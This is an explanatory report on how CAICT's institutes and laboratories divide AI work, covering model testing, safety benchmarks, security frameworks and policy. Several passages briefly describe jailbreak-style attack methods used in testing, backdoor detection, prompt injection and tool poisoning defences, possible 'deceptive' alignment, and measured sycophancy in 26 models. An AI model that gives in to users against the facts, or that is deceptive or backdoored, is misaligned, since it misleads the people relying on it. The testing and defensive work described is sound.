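# Which parts of CAICT work on AI: its research institutes, their tasks and their overlaps

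## What CAICT is and how it is divided

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a state research body in Beijing. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecommunications, software and much of manufacturing. GlobalAutoRegs' *China Academy of Information and Communication Technology*, a short profile on a vehicle regulation website, dates the academy to 1957. It was formerly called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research (CATR), a name some people in the industry still used in 2018, according to the *Knowledge Base* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The academy originally worked on telecommunications and took up AI much later, together with cloud computing, big data and blockchain.

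CAICT's *产品服务导册* (2021), a guide to its products and services, gives the academy's legal status as a research institution directly under MIIT, a type of body called a *shiye danwei* (事业单位, public institution). Such a body carries out public tasks for the state but is neither a government department nor a company. CAICT also offers services to firms and local governments, but the ministry keeps the power to issue rules. It is less clear how far the academy speaks for the ministry. DigiChina thought in 2018 that senior CAICT staff put forward the MIIT view in their articles, and that the academy's white papers were partly an effort by MIIT to claim a role in fields where several parts of the party-state were competing. A CAICT report on AI is therefore a good guide to the ministry's concerns but does not reliably show what it has decided.

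CAICT does four kinds of work. It advises government on policy. According to its 2021 guide, it had led the support work on drafting 17 national-level and 112 ministry-level documents since 2013, and the policies it supported include the State Council's AI development plan and MIIT's three-year AI action plan. It helps write technical standards for products and organisations. It tests and certifies products, from network equipment and phones to data centres and AI systems. It also studies industries, which in practice means publishing white papers, monitoring markets, advising on planning and running industry alliances.

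The four overlap more than a list suggests. In the guide, CAICT advertises itself as the only platform in China that covers the whole chain, from research on a new technology through standards and trials to certification and promotion. CAICT may therefore test a company's product against a standard it helped draft, under a policy it helped write. DigiChina gave the example of 5G, where MIIT oversaw the national equipment trials and CAICT was a key technical certifier in the group that promoted the technology. The guide's AI entry also lists different kinds of work together on a single page, including trials of key AI technologies, tests of "trustworthy AI" (CAICT's label for AI that is reliable, explainable, fair and protective of data), the grading of AI systems, work on standards, and policy research. It does not say which institute does any of this work.

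### Institutes, laboratories and outside bodies

An institute (研究所) is a research division inside CAICT. It has a director and departments and can publish reports under its own name, but it is not an independent organisation. CAICT can create a new institute when a subject grows. At the end of 2018, for instance, it set up one for networked factories and connected devices, described in CAICT's *Institute of Industrial Internet & Internet of Things*. Besides researching internet domain names, blockchain and the identifiers that let machines recognise one another, that institute builds, operates and maintains network infrastructure.

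CAICT's testing and certification business uses the brand China Telecommunication Technology Labs (CTTL), according to the Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*. CTTL-Terminals' *Introduction to CTTL Terminal Labs* lists more than 500 employees, over 20,000 square metres of space and equipment worth more than 1 billion yuan for the part that tests phones and other terminals. This part runs a quality system based on ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Chinese and American accreditation bodies have approved it, and mobile operators such as AT&T and Vodafone have authorised it.

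Accreditation distinguishes CAICT's laboratories from its institutes more than testing does, because institutes can also run tests, as the AI Research Institute does. Readers of an institute's published test results rely on CAICT's own standing, while a laboratory certificate is also backed by outside bodies that have examined the laboratory. A laboratory's scope reveals little about its AI work. For example, CTTL-Terminals lists artificial intelligence among its technical directions, alongside the industrial internet and virtual reality, but that alone doesn't show that it evaluates large language models.

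CAICT also runs or belongs to bodies outside the academy. It provides the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) and is one of several institutions in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Their members are not CAICT staff, and a document from either body is not automatically a CAICT document. CAICT has not always distinguished clearly between its own work and the alliance's. In December 2024 it wrote that it had launched the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for large models, through the alliance, but in January 2026 it wrote that the alliance had launched the benchmark.

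### The units with AI work

The closest source to an organisation chart is CAICT's 2021 guide, which sorts services by theme. The table below therefore draws on separate documents, some of them undated, rather than on a current organisation page. Two of these are reports with an institute's name on the cover: CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), a white paper on data security in AI, and CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on how industry should govern AI risks. The evidence linking the industrial internet institute to AI is weaker. It comes from a news digest, GMT8 Press' *China Institute of Information and Communications Research Institute (CAICT) publishes "Research Report"* (2026), which describes a study of data services and connects these services with "AI+", the government's programme to spread AI through the economy.

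| Chinese name | English name | Task, in one line | Basis and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人工智能研究所 | AI Research Institute | Tests models, writes on AI risk and governance, works on standards | Report cover, CAICT, December 2024; later job titles |
| 云计算与大数据研究所 | Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute | Cloud, data and computing services; earlier also AI testing | Older accounts of CAICT's AI testing |
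| 安全研究所 | Security Research Institute | Network, data and information security, including data security in AI | Report cover, CAICT, August 2019 |
| 工业互联网与物联网研究所 | Institute of Industrial Internet and Internet of Things | Industrial networks, identifiers and data services for industry | Undated institute page, CAICT; GMT8 Press, January 2026 |
| 泰尔终端实验室 | CTTL-Terminals (a laboratory) | Tests and certifies phones and other devices, with AI in its scope | Undated laboratory page, CTTL-Terminals |
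| 互联网法律研究中心 | Internet Law Research Center | Research on internet law and emerging legal questions | DigiChina, October 2018 |

The evidence is stronger for some rows of the table than for others. It is strongest for the AI Research Institute, because several documents from between December 2024 and October 2026 agree on it. The evidence that the Security Research Institute works on AI is just as explicit, but it comes from the white paper, which is seven years old, and CAICT has since gained an institute with AI in its name. The law centre is in the table because AI regulation falls naturally within its subject, but DigiChina mentioned the centre without connecting it to AI.

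### How to tell which unit did a piece of work

The cover is the first place to check which institute produced a CAICT publication, and the copyright notice is the second. The 2019 white paper names the Security Research Institute on its cover and as the copyright holder, and anyone who quotes the paper must cite the institute as the source. The 2024 risk report names the AI Research Institute on its cover, but CAICT as a whole holds the copyright, and the notice gives only "CAICT" (中国信息通信研究院) as the source to cite. Citations that follow this notice omit the institute, which is probably one reason why so much second-hand writing on CAICT's AI work does not distinguish between its units.

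By January 2026 the cover no longer named the institute either. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), on the governance of AI safety, bears only the academy's name, and its title gives the year as 2025. The foreword thanks universities, a bank, a coal research institute, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and two telephone companies, but none of CAICT's own divisions. In the report's treatment of model risks, the only sign of a division's involvement is on page 12, which credits the AI Research Institute with test data on hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things fluently. The institute found hallucinated output in more than 10% of cases for language models and more than 30% for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

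The AI Research Institute very likely had a large part in writing the 2026 report, but the evidence doesn't prove that it was the author. The report credits the institute for data, which shows that the institute ran the tests. It also names the 2024 risk report as one of its foundations and keeps that report's division of AI risks into those inside the technology and those that arise from its use. This shows that the writers had read the earlier report or had worked on it. It is therefore safer to say that CAICT published the 2026 report and that the report contains test results from the AI Research Institute.

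Job titles supply some of the missing details. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) identified Wei Kai as director of the AI Research Institute in *信通院人工智能所所长一行到亚信安全参观交流* (2026), its report on his visit to the security company AsiaInfo Security in September 2026. A month later, the newspaper reporters 王, 李 and 王 (2026) introduced Wu Tongning as the institute's deputy director in *视频｜中国信通院人工智能研究所巫彤宁：AI要落地，标准要先行*. At an industry conference, Wu explained a government campaign to develop companies that supply AI applications and took questions on AI standards. So the institute's leaders deal with policy and standards as well as tests. AI Standards Hub's profile *Naying Hu* lists Hu in the institute's Department of Safety and Governance.

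A person's job title shows where they work, but it is weaker evidence of who produced a document than the document's cover. People can also hold more than one post. According to the same profile, Hu heads a group in an AIIA committee, and a talk given in that role would belong to the alliance.

When nothing else shows which part of CAICT produced a document, the contact details or footnotes may. CTTL-Terminals has its own telephone number and mailbox, so an announcement that lists them points to that laboratory. The 2021 guide ends with an address, a telephone number and a mailbox for the academy as a whole, which don't identify an institute. In the 2024 risk report, the footnote on CAICT's earlier white paper on trustworthy AI names an outside partner, the research arm of the retailer JD, but no institute within CAICT.

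### One word for safety and security

English speakers tend to distinguish *safety*, which concerns harm from error, unpredictable behaviour or careless use, from *security*, which concerns attackers. Chinese has one common word for both, *anquan* (安全). The 2021 guide's chapter on network and digital security includes defending networks against intrusion, preventing telephone fraud, emergency management and workplace safety, all of which fall under *anquan*.

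The 2024 risk report uses *anquan* just as broadly. CAICT distinguishes *neisheng anquan* (内生安全), problems that originate within an AI system, from *yansheng anquan* (衍生安全), problems that follow from its use. The first group includes poisoned training data and software vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code remotely, both of which are called security problems in English. It also includes the inability to fully explain how a large model reaches its output, which an English-speaking researcher would class as a safety or reliability problem. The second group includes privacy leaks, deepfake fraud, lost jobs, energy use and the misuse of AI for chemical or nuclear weapons. CAICT thus divides problems by whether their causes lie inside or outside the technology, which does not match the English distinction between safety and security.

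The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which makes some names hard to translate. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, a change that drew attention because it seemed to signal new priorities. The usual Chinese name, 人工智能安全研究所, fits both titles equally well. In its 2026 report, CAICT gave the old name in Chinese and left the new one in English. The web address of CAICT's own page on the AI industry's voluntary *anquan* commitments contains both "security" and "safety".

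The word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, which contributes to an overlap between two CAICT institutes. The Security Research Institute has *anquan* in its Chinese name, where its English name has only "security", and the AI Research Institute also writes about *anquan* in AI. Poisoned or leaking training data falls within the Security Research Institute's 2019 subject and also appears in the AI Research Institute's 2024 report. The 2021 guide had the same overlap before the AI Research Institute's name appeared on these reports. It put tests of trustworthy AI in the chapter on information technology and tests of AI *anquan* in the chapter on security, though a test for robustness against manipulated inputs could go in either.

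Compounds of *anquan* help a little. *Wangluo anquan* (网络安全) is network security and *shuju anquan* (数据安全) is data security, both long-standing fields of the Security Research Institute. *Rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), AI *anquan*, is less clear. In the 2026 report, CAICT distinguishes it from the two older fields, saying that its risks take more varied forms, its defences are still experimental and its testing is harder. This distinction does not assign the subject to an institute. If an English summary credits CAICT's "security" team with a piece of AI work, the Security Research Institute may be named on the original's cover, or "security" may only be a translation of *anquan*.

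## Who tests AI models: the Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute and the AI Research Institute

CAICT has tested other organisations' AI systems since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. The earliest known document that names CAICT's AI Research Institute dates from years later. The main documents on the early tests do not name the Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute, though many descriptions of CAICT assign the tests to it. That attribution is plausible because the institute covers the data and computing power that AI systems need.

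### The trustworthy AI tests

By 2021 CAICT was testing AI under the label "trustworthy AI". That year, it and JD Explore Academy published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The white paper starts from principles that governments had already endorsed, such as those of the G20, and discusses how to build them into products. It recommends federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stay with their owners, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. It also calls for new laws, commercial insurance for AI and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence.

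According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT sorted its tests into three groups: product tests, assessments of "application maturity", and tests for trustworthiness risks. The first two mainly measured how useful a system was, for example how well it translated. The third dealt largely with content governance, though the paper could not determine which content CAICT was looking for. The paper judged that the programme had limited relevance to safety. A company that advertised passing a trustworthy AI test in those years may have shown only that its product worked well.

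The programme was still popular. According to CAICT's registration page for the tests, it covered 107 products and services from more than 60 companies in 2021, and almost 300 products in total. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax.

The claim that the Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute ran the early tests rests on second-hand descriptions. The white paper names no institute inside CAICT, and the registration page credits the 2021 tests to an MIIT key laboratory inside CAICT. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* has a table of who took part in each project, with columns for CAICT, its industry alliance and the key laboratory, but none for an institute. The claim may well be right, but "CAICT" is the safer attribution for a test from before December 2024.

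### The AI Research Institute takes over

No CAICT notice founding the AI Research Institute is known, so its founding date is uncertain. The earliest dated document known to name the institute is the risk governance report of December 2024. The institute existed by then, and probably some months earlier, since its staff had already completed a full report. The 2021 white paper and CAICT's 2021 service guide do not mention it, but neither assigns AI work to any institute, so the omission is weak evidence that it did not yet exist.

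No known order transfers AI testing from one institute to the other. In the December 2024 report, CAICT describes its framework for managing risk as an extension of the 2021 white paper and keeps the same guiding principles: control and reliability, transparency, privacy, clear responsibility, and inclusiveness. The AI Research Institute had therefore taken up the trustworthy AI work, at least on paper. The January 2026 report includes the institute's hallucination data, so the institute probably now does at least part of CAICT's model testing. It is unclear whether it does all of the testing.

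In autumn 2026, Wei Kai was the institute's director and Wu Tongning its deputy director. Yicai, citing AsiaInfo Security, reported that when Wei visited the company, the two sides discussed AI safety governance and other topics and agreed to cooperate in several areas.

Only one of the institute's departments is known by name, the Department of Safety and Governance, where Hu Naying works. Hu's undated profile on the AI Standards Hub website uses both "AI Institute" and "Artificial Intelligence Research Institute", so readers can treat the two names as the same body. The department may be involved in CAICT's safety tests. In August 2024 an account on the messaging service WeChat called "CAICT AI安全治理" (CAICT AI safety governance) recruited models for the next round of these tests. The account's name is very close to the department's, but this doesn't prove that the department ran the tests.

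The institute also works on particular industries. It co-wrote a study on the compliant use of large models in finance with a committee of the National Internet Finance Association of China, according to a footnote in CAICT's January 2026 report.

### What the Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute does now

The Cloud Computing and Big Data Institute still exists, and part of its work matters to AI but doesn't involve testing it. Wei Li, one of the institute's deputy directors, is responsible for cloud computing, open source, digital transformation, the "computing internet" and computing services, according to an undated speaker biography from MWC Shanghai, a telecommunications trade show. Companies use cloud and computing services to rent the processing power to train and run models. Wei Li also leads a cloud computing group in the China Communications Standards Association, chairs the association's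 committee on cloud standards and open source, and has written more than 50 standards.

The biography does not mention AI testing, but it covers only one deputy director's responsibilities and also omits the institute's data work, which is in its name. A colleague could have a portfolio that touches on AI. Still, crediting a current model test to this institute would require a document that says so. The biography calls it the "Yunda Institute", from the short form of its Chinese name, which some readers may not recognise.

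### How the AI Safety Benchmark works

CAICT launched the AI Safety Benchmark with AIIA in April 2024 and published the first results that month. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, covers the first batch of evaluations in 2026, for which the procedure is easiest to follow.

CAICT first invites Chinese companies to register the models or products they want it to assess. Companies have a commercial reason to accept. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites several experts who said that companies use their scores to show customers the quality of their products. CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July.

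CAICT tests a model by giving it a large number of inputs and examining its responses. Some inputs are plain questions, while others use attack methods, in which testers phrase or disguise a request to get around the model's safeguards. CAICT added attack methods as a separate part of the benchmark in August 2024 to see how a model behaves when someone is trying to misuse it.

The collection of test items has grown quickly. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* put it at 400,000 questions in Chinese, covering text, images and video. CAICT reported more than 500,000 inputs in December 2024. By January 2026 it reported over 1 million, with more than 20 attack methods and more than 30 types of safety problem. The number of attack methods can't be compared with the over 80 attack templates mentioned in the 2024 report, because a template is a single pattern of wording and one method can produce many of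 them.

CAICT groups the safety problems into three areas. The first, which it calls "bottom lines and red lines", covers illegal and politically sensitive content. The second, data security, covers personal privacy and company secrets. The third, social ethics, ranges from discrimination and insults to mental health, and includes a category called "AI consciousness", which tests a model's output for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says it is unclear whether CAICT treats such output as a sign of the model's real inclinations or only worries that users will believe it.

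The political category affects comparisons with foreign results. A model can lose marks for an answer that breaks Chinese political limits but that a British or American tester would not count as harmful. The overall score therefore combines compliance with Chinese content rules and safety as it is usually understood elsewhere into a single figure.

In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark as version 2.0, with five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. The 2026 evaluations also have five categories, but different ones. According to ChinAI, they are:

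- the internal safety of AI, including tests of models that write code
- AI platforms, such as the trustworthiness of the platforms on which companies develop large models
- AI applications, including smartphones
- safety and security capabilities that use AI, such as automated tests with agents
- AI infrastructure, with an assessment of how far AI writes code on its own.

The 2026 list covers much more than models. A certificate from this programme may be for a phone or a development platform, so a reader should check what was certified before citing it as evidence that a model is safe.

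After the tests, CAICT grades the results, issues certificates and publishes findings. It has graded coding models by four levels of risk (controllable, low, medium and high) and published percentages for other tests. Some published results may not come from the registration procedure. CAICT releases results for particular quarters, and the public summary of the latest results does not show whether the developers had signed up or received certificates.

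### Fangsheng and other benchmarks

Fangsheng (方升), named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history, is CAICT's general platform for evaluating AI. It covers the capabilities of AI products, their applications, the maturity of the services around them, and safety. The AI Safety Benchmark became its safety component. A company can therefore do well in a Fangsheng evaluation for reasons unrelated to safety.

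CAICT launched a first version of the platform in 2022 and a second in 2023, both under other names. Fangsheng appears to be version 3.0, which CAICT published with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the State Key Laboratory for Cognitive Intelligence and Tianjin University. In a 2024 research report on the system, CAICT listed support for regulation as one of the system's four main purposes. It also compared the hidden safety risks of AI to a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI could take over from humanity.

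Version 2.0 of the safety benchmark dates from 2025, two years after version 2.0 of the general platform, Fangsheng. The benchmark may now be less closely tied to Fangsheng. The evidence that it is part of the platform dates from 2024, and CAICT did not mention Fangsheng when it presented the new version of the benchmark in January 2026.

*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that another body under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, was recruiting companies and experts to build its own AI safety benchmark. The centre argued that existing frameworks were not good enough. Its benchmark would cover 31 risks in areas such as content, privacy and fairness, and CAICT already tests much of this. An English headline about "MIIT's AI safety benchmark" could therefore refer to either the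 centre's work or CAICT's.

### What the tests have found

The most detailed published test is for models that write code and has more than 15,000 items. CAICT took code from open-source projects, used it to generate risky examples, and added attack methods to turn these into malicious instructions. The set covers nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods.

In July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. The summary does not include the thresholds between grades, so it is hard to judge how alarming these results are.

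The AI Research Institute's hallucination rates, above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal ones, are hard to interpret. In the same January 2026 report, CAICT distinguishes tests that compare an answer with reliable outside sources from tests that check whether it fits the user's request and the earlier conversation, but the published rates do not separate the two. CAICT also does not list the models or provide sample questions, and a hallucination rate depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The higher multimodal rate might reflect a real weakness in models that handle images, or simply harder questions.

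Two further results come from a November 2025 CAICT report that ChinAI translated. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group jointly tested DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 6% of cases the reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". CAICT also wrote that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 showed a 200% rise in harmful output under attack. Taken literally, this means the rate tripled, but ChinAI does not give the starting rate, so the absolute increase is unclear.

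The newest results are from a test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. CAICT published them in November 2026 as part of the benchmark's third-quarter round. It tested whether 26 models kept to the facts, their own judgement and their principles. On average the models gave in 9.4% of the time, and the worst did so 25.5% of the time, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026).

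That average is misleading because the models form two groups. Fourteen had rates above 10%, eleven had rates below 5%, and only one fell in between. Since eleven models stayed under 5%, a low rate is achievable.

| Result | Published | Who CAICT names as tester | Can readers tell which model it was? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk grades for 15 coding models | July 2025 | CAICT | Companies named, but the summary does not match grades to models | ChinAI |
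| Sensitive content in 6% of reasoning | November 2025 | CAICT and Ant Group | Yes, DeepSeek R1 | ChinAI |
| Harmful output up 200% under attack | November 2025 | CAICT | No | ChinAI |
| Hallucination above 10% and 30% | January 2026 | AI Research Institute | No | CAICT |
| Sycophancy in 26 models | November 2026 | CAICT | No | TMTPost |

Only the hallucination figures are attributed to a specific institute. The AI Research Institute is the most likely source of the other figures, since it is the only CAICT institute described in a recent document as testing models, but those figures should be attributed to CAICT as a whole.

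### What anonymous results leave out

Most of the results that CAICT publishes are anonymous, as ChinAI points out. In the coding test, nine models came from Alibaba and nine models received the medium grade, but nothing in the summary suggests that these were the same nine. A software company that uses a Qwen model cannot tell from these figures whether it has chosen one of the two high-risk models. Without names, outside researchers cannot repeat the test on the same model to check its grade, and nobody can compare a model with its successor in the next round to see whether the developer fixed the problem.

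Certificates only partly fill the gap. Companies have strong reason to publicise good results and can keep bad ones to themselves, so the public is likely to hear about individual models mainly when they have done well in tests.

The developers publish little that would help. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. All three companies from CAICT's coding test are among the nine. The nine companies may have tested more models in private, or had CAICT test them, but the count could not have included results that didn't name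 the model.

In January 2026, CAICT acknowledged that AI safety test results from different institutions are difficult to compare because the industry has no agreed test methods, datasets or measures.

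## Security, policy, devices and industry: the other units with AI work

The Security Research Institute (安全研究所) published on AI for years before the AI Research Institute's name first appeared on a report cover in December 2024. Its white paper on data security in AI came out in August 2019, and a framework for securing AI systems followed in December 2020. Far fewer documents connect the policy, device and industrial units with AI.

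### The Security Research Institute

The institute's older business is protecting networks and data. The security chapter of CAICT's 2021 service guide gives examples of this kind of work, though it doesn't say which institute handles which system. It lists MIIT's command platform for network security emergencies, a warning system for attacks on the industrial internet, a system for checking the registered identity of phone users, and a national do-not-call service. Several of these belong to the ministry, and the guide also lists support for day-to-day supervision, so CAICT's security staff are closer to enforcement than its researchers in most other fields.

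According to the same chapter's entry on AI, in 2021 CAICT offered security tests for deepfake, speech recognition and face recognition products and monitored such products for threats. CAICT also described building two platforms, one to test data security in AI and one to monitor AI products in use. Judging by the subject, the Security Research Institute probably did this work.

The 2020 framework, *人工智能安全框架（2020年）* (魏, 魏 and colleagues, 2020), is much easier to attribute because the institute's name is on the cover and it is listed as lead author. The institute worked with Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360, the start-up RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau. They wrote it for companies, which they believed invested in building AI but little in protecting it.

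The core of the framework is a ladder of five levels. 魏 and colleagues adapted it from a model for ordinary computer networks that Robert M. Lee, an analyst at the security training organisation SANS, published in 2015. Each level builds on the one below it, takes more effort and brings a smaller return:

1. **Architecture security.** The company builds protection into the system itself. A self-driving car, for example, hands control back to the driver in a dangerous situation.
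2. **Passive defence.** The company adds fixed protection around the system, such as a filter for manipulated inputs.
3. **Active defence.** Specialists watch the running system, investigate incidents and restore service.
4. **Threat intelligence.** The specialists collect information about threats and use it to update their defences.
5. **Counterattack.** The company traces the attacker and takes legal action, which is milder than the name suggests.

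In 2020 only the first two levels had techniques to support them, and the framework left the other three to future research. The available techniques also had clear limits. One method for catching manipulated images reduces an image's colour depth and smooths its pixels, then runs the model on both the original and the simplified version. If the model's two answers differ widely, the image has probably been manipulated.

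Backdoors are harder to find, because a model with a backdoor misbehaves only when its input contains a hidden trigger. One detection method needed samples of the poisoned training data, which a defender rarely has. Another calculated, for each label, the smallest change that would make the model assign that label to other inputs. An unusually small change suggested a backdoor, but the method took a lot of computation and didn't suit large triggers or backdoors with several targets.

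魏 and colleagues also counted research papers using an academic search engine in November 2020. Papers on AI security risks rose from 3,170 in 2010 to 28,700 in 2019, and papers on defences rose from 1,570 to 12,600. These counts depend heavily on the search terms, so the growth in both is more reliable than the gap between them.

The framework covers only *neisheng anquan*, the term the AI Research Institute used in 2024 for problems originating within an AI system. It leaves misuse mainly to laws and regulators, although it includes a section on defending against deepfakes. The later writers might have drawn on the framework, since they use the same term, but they could also have taken it from elsewhere.

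CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance provides better evidence of a connection. In the foreword, CAICT lists a 2022 edition of the framework, *人工智能安全框架（2022年）*, among the works the report builds on, but doesn't name its author. The Security Research Institute is the most likely author, since the title matches that of its 2020 framework except for the year. "2022" could also be a mistake for 2020, in which case the institute is certainly the author. But another unit could have taken over the series by 2022, so it is safer to attribute that edition to CAICT as a whole.

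### The institute's report on large models

The latest known report that names the Security Research Institute as an author is *大模型安全研究报告（2024年）*, on the security of large models. CAICT shares the copyright with Alibaba Cloud, which a note at the end lists as joint author with the institute. The institute and the company wrote the core chapters and edited the whole report. They began in February 2024, surveyed suppliers of large models and companies that use them for security work, then collected comments and had experts review the draft. More than thirty organisations took part.

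The first half of the report covers how to protect large models. It divides a system into training data, model, platform and application, then ranks the risks in each part by likelihood and impact. The serious risks include poisoned data, hallucination, bias, flaws in development tools and illegal output. Hallucination and bias can arise without an attacker, so the institute's work is broader than its English name suggests. According to the report, training a model on human ratings could also lead to "deceptive" alignment, because the process may reward a strategy that only looks right.

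Many of the recommended defences are practical. To resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model reads, developers can put the real task after the user's text and mark off that text with special symbols. For plugins, which let a model act in other software, the report recommends that the user approve risky steps such as deleting an email. Like CAICT's model tests, the report treats control of content as part of *anquan*, and it recommends that developers screen training data for the 11 kinds of illegal and nine kinds of harmful content in China's rules on online information.

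The second half asks how far large models can help security staff. The report grades different uses by maturity, with a higher number for a more mature use:

| Task for a large model | Grade in 2024 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about security | L4 | Almost every security model on the market did this |
| Producing threat intelligence | L3 | Some security companies had products |
| Checking apps for misuse of personal data | L3 | CAICT had released a model, Zhiyu (智御), to advise developers |
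| Auditing code | L2 | Some companies were trying it in their tools, with useful results |
| Sorting data by sensitivity | L2 | Models could learn classification standards and read unstructured data |
| Detecting harmful text, images and audio | L2 | Already in use on social media |
| Finding unknown software flaws | L1 | Early research, with many false alarms |

These grades are judgements about products and their known weaknesses, without accuracy figures. Participants in the report included 360, Qi An Xin and NSFOCUS, which sell security products and have an interest in favourable grades. The third row also relies on a CAICT product, Zhiyu. The report doesn't identify the unit that built it. Because Zhiyu gives advice on personal data in apps, it could have come from the Security Research Institute or from the laboratory that tests phones.

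The lowest grade is out of date, because language models have since found many previously unknown software flaws.

The institute's role in standards is less clear than its role in reports. In 2020 魏 and colleagues listed three industry standards in preparation at the China Communications Standards Association, covering the basic security of AI products, data security on AI service platforms, and the resistance of face recognition to manipulated inputs. The list doesn't name the drafters, so it doesn't establish that the institute wrote any of them.

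### The policy and law units

The Internet Law Research Center (互联网法律研究中心) studies the law and policy of telecommunications, the internet and big data. It also covers international rules, including market opening under the World Trade Organization, according to Porchlight Books' *Caict*, an undated author profile on a bookseller's website. The centre advises government departments on legislation and policy and brings officials and companies together. The profile doesn't mention AI, though AI regulation would fit into this work because rules on AI often concern online services and personal data.

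The Policy and Economics Research Institute (政策与经济研究所) is another likely source of CAICT's advice on AI rules, judging by its name, but that is weak evidence. Neither the 2021 service guide nor the January 2026 report mentions any AI work by the institute.

CAICT as a whole advises on AI policy. Besides supporting national AI plans, it has helped with two MIIT programmes, according to the 2021 guide. One invites companies to compete to solve set AI problems, and the other creates pilot zones for AI applications.

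CAICT's January 2026 report compares AI rules in the EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore and China, and describes the Chinese system as a chain of algorithm filings, safety assessments and enforcement campaigns. It also covers recent drafts, such as MIIT's August 2025 measures on services for AI ethics and the internet regulator's January 2026 rules for companion chatbots.

The report also describes how short-video platforms still carried a lot of unlabelled AI content despite the rules. CAICT attributed this partly to the cost of computing and to inaccurate detection of hidden labels. A label in a file's metadata can also disappear when somebody compresses or edits the file.

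Either policy unit could have written this material, but so could the AI Research Institute, whose deputy director speaks publicly about policy. The foreword includes thanks to two outside legal bodies, China University of Political Science and Law and the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It also lists a 2024 CAICT paper on AI governance, *人工智能治理蓝皮书（2024年）*, as a basis for the report's general policy requirements. That paper's topic fits the work of a policy unit, but the foreword doesn't identify who wrote it.

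### The terminal laboratory

CTTL-Terminals (泰尔终端实验室) tests and certifies phones and other devices. It works on AI because phones now come with agents, AI programs that can open apps and complete tasks for the user. An agent that misinterprets a request or follows a malicious one could send a message or make a payment the user never wanted.

The laboratory has built a tool called M-ARC to look for such problems. It examines an app's code and models how the app behaves when it runs, whereas the AI Safety Benchmark examines a model's answers. CAICT says in an undated announcement that M-ARC has 96 special rules, 47 of them written for mobile agents. They cover eight kinds of risk, including actions without the user's confirmation and the abuse of accessibility services. These services help disabled people use a phone, but they can also let an app read the screen and press buttons.

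M-ARC also checks how an agent uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. It looks for ten kinds of serious flaw, such as "tool poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a tool or its description to mislead the agent. It gives developers a report that locates the risky code and suggests what to fix first. CAICT claims a high detection rate but gives no figure, and the number of rules is weak evidence of how well M-ARC detects flaws. The laboratory has used M-ARC on two popular phone agents and has begun drafting specifications for evaluating others.

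The laboratory also works on connections between agents. It released a protocol called Agent Security Link with the International Internet Finance Authentication Alliance and more than twenty companies. CAICT said in another undated announcement that agents have trouble verifying each other's identity and that attackers can fake a connection or alter the data passing through it.

The clearest dated example is from 15 April 2026, when an industry working group discussed the laboratory's draft standard for the security of AI devices (CAICT, 2026). CAICT explicitly attributes all three projects to the laboratory.

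### The Industrial Internet and Internet of Things Institute

The Industrial Internet and Internet of Things Institute (工业互联网与物联网研究所) mainly works on the infrastructure beneath industrial applications, including a system of identifiers for machines and products. An identifier works rather like a web address. A company looks up the code on a part and finds the information stored about it.

The Institute of Industrial Internet & Internet of Things says on its page that it developed software for this system and began a trial on the national top-level nodes, the central points that direct each lookup. CAICT put these nodes in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chongqing and Wuhan. By July 2021 the system connected 12,343 companies and held more than 15.2 billion registered identifiers.

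The institute has also built a tool for measuring blockchain performance, but its page doesn't list AI among the institute's tasks. Its known link to AI is still the report on data services that GMT8 Press covered on 27 January 2026. The institute expected these services to become more flexible in design, more deeply embedded in industry and more valuable, with closer integration of governance. The report covers a market that supports AI but doesn't show that the institute develops or tests AI systems.

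CAICT's 2021 guide lists planning advice on industrial AI under industrial electronics, next to advice on integrated circuits and advanced computing, so another unit may well have provided it, although it sounds like a task for this institute.

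## Where the units overlap and how their work is joined

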